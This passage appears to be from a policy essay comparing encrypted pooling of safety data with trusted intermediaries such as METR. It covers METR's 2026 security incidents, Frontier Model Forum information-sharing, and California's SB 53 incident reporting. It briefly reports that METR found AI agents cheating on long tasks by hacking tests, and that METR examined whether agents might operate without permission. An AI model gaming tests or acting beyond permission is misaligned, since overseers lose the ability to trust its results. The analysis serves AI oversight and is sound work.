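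Even so, METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, a flaw in an app that a researcher had put online let an attacker steal a key to publicly available models. The attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing over three weeks before METR noticed. In May, hackers systematically probed METR's systems while a bug in one of its websites exposed a database of unpublished test results. METR had meant the database to hold only non-sensitive data, but some output from sensitive models had accidentally ended up there. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. METR (2026) believes the hackers never discovered it and nobody took sensitive information, though it calls both incidents near misses. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public websites from its internal systems.

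Courts and regulators could also force disclosure. METR's private reports set out each company's secrets in readable form, so a litigant would have an obvious reason to request them, and a confidentiality agreement does not generally override a court order. An encrypted count creates no readable record of each company's secrets, and once the trustees have deleted their key shares, they have nothing useful to hand over.

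### Sharing details, and reporting to the state

Developers also share some safety information directly. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under a March 2025 agreement, members tell each other about flaws in models, such as new jailbreaks; people or methods that threaten the models' security; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* gives no figures for how much the members have shared.

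This kind of sharing serves a different purpose from a joint count. A developer that wants to block a new jailbreak needs to know how it works, and gains little from knowing how many the industry found last quarter. Outsiders could use that number to tell whether the problem is growing, while the details would mostly help attackers. In March 2025 the forum proposed three tiers for the results of biological safety tests: those to publish, those to show only to trusted experts, and those to keep private. A joint total might allow developers to publish something about the results in the two restricted tiers.

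California has made a public body the intermediary. Under SB 53, the 2025 law that set the threshold of 10^26 operations, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They normally have 15 days after discovering an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

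The office can read every report it receives and ask questions about it. Developers can't quietly stop reporting, because the law provides for fines of up to $1 million per violation. But the office's yearly report, like any total from a few contributors, may expose one of them. If it lists a single incident and the newspapers have already covered one, readers will know whose it was. The number may also be misleading, because developers can report only what they notice. A company that monitors its models closely may report three incidents while a careless one reports none. An encrypted count would have the same flaw, but the office can at least ask a developer that reports no incidents how it looks for them.

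### Encrypted pooling or an intermediary

The two approaches differ most in what happens when a number looks wrong. METR examined runs in which an AI agent seemed to have completed a long task and found that the agent had cheated in some of them, for example by hacking the test. An encrypted count would have included those runs among the successes. The developers could agree beforehand on an automatic check for cheating, but it would catch only the kinds they had thought of.

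| | Encrypted pooling | Trusted intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of evidence | Numbers defined in advance, such as SCRAM's 161 | Models, their reasoning, internal documents and private incident reports |
| Questioning odd data | Only through checks planned in advance | The assessor can ask the company or run another test |
| After a break-in or court order | Unreadable entries, unless enough trustees also give up their key shares | Readable secrets of every participant |
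| Cost | Little computing, but long negotiations over definitions | Expert staff, strong security and separate legal agreements |
| Withdrawing | Visible if the list of contributors is public | Silent in METR's pilot, illegal under a reporting law |
| What outsiders can check | The whole calculation, but not whether the entries are true | Only the evidence that companies allow the assessor to publish |

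Neither approach has a well-documented price. METR, which is funded by donations, said in its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) that it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of work, including risk assessment. The real cost is higher, because this figure excludes the model access that companies provide for free and the time of their own staff, which METR describes as substantial. An encrypted count of a few numbers should cost much less to repeat, because the developers can reuse the software and the question. But the first round could be expensive, since the developers would have to agree on prompts, graders and thresholds.

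An intermediary is most useful when nobody yet knows how to measure a risk. An assessor with broad access can follow up anything strange in a transcript, compare a company's statements with its system records, and report a problem that nobody thought to include in a questionnaire. METR examined whether a company's own AI agents might start operating without permission, and it's hard to think of a few numbers that the developers could have encrypted and pooled to answer that question instead.

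Encrypted pooling makes most sense when the public wants regular answers to a fixed question and the contributors can't agree on anyone to trust. All four companies in METR's pilot were American. A Chinese developer might refuse to open its internal systems to an American nonprofit, and an American developer would probably feel the same about a Chinese institute. Both might still contribute a number to an encrypted count if each side chose some of the trustees and neither side's trustees could decrypt anything alone.

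The five developers could also combine the two approaches. After all five had posted their entries, a public random draw would pick one developer, and an assessor would check that developer's entry against its test records. The developer would reveal the random number behind its entry only to the assessor, who would learn one failure count per round. If D entered a false count every round, it would have a 67% chance of being picked at least once in five rounds. D would have to keep the transcripts of all 1,000 prompts in case it was picked, and the assessor would have to be able to tell real transcripts from invented ones.
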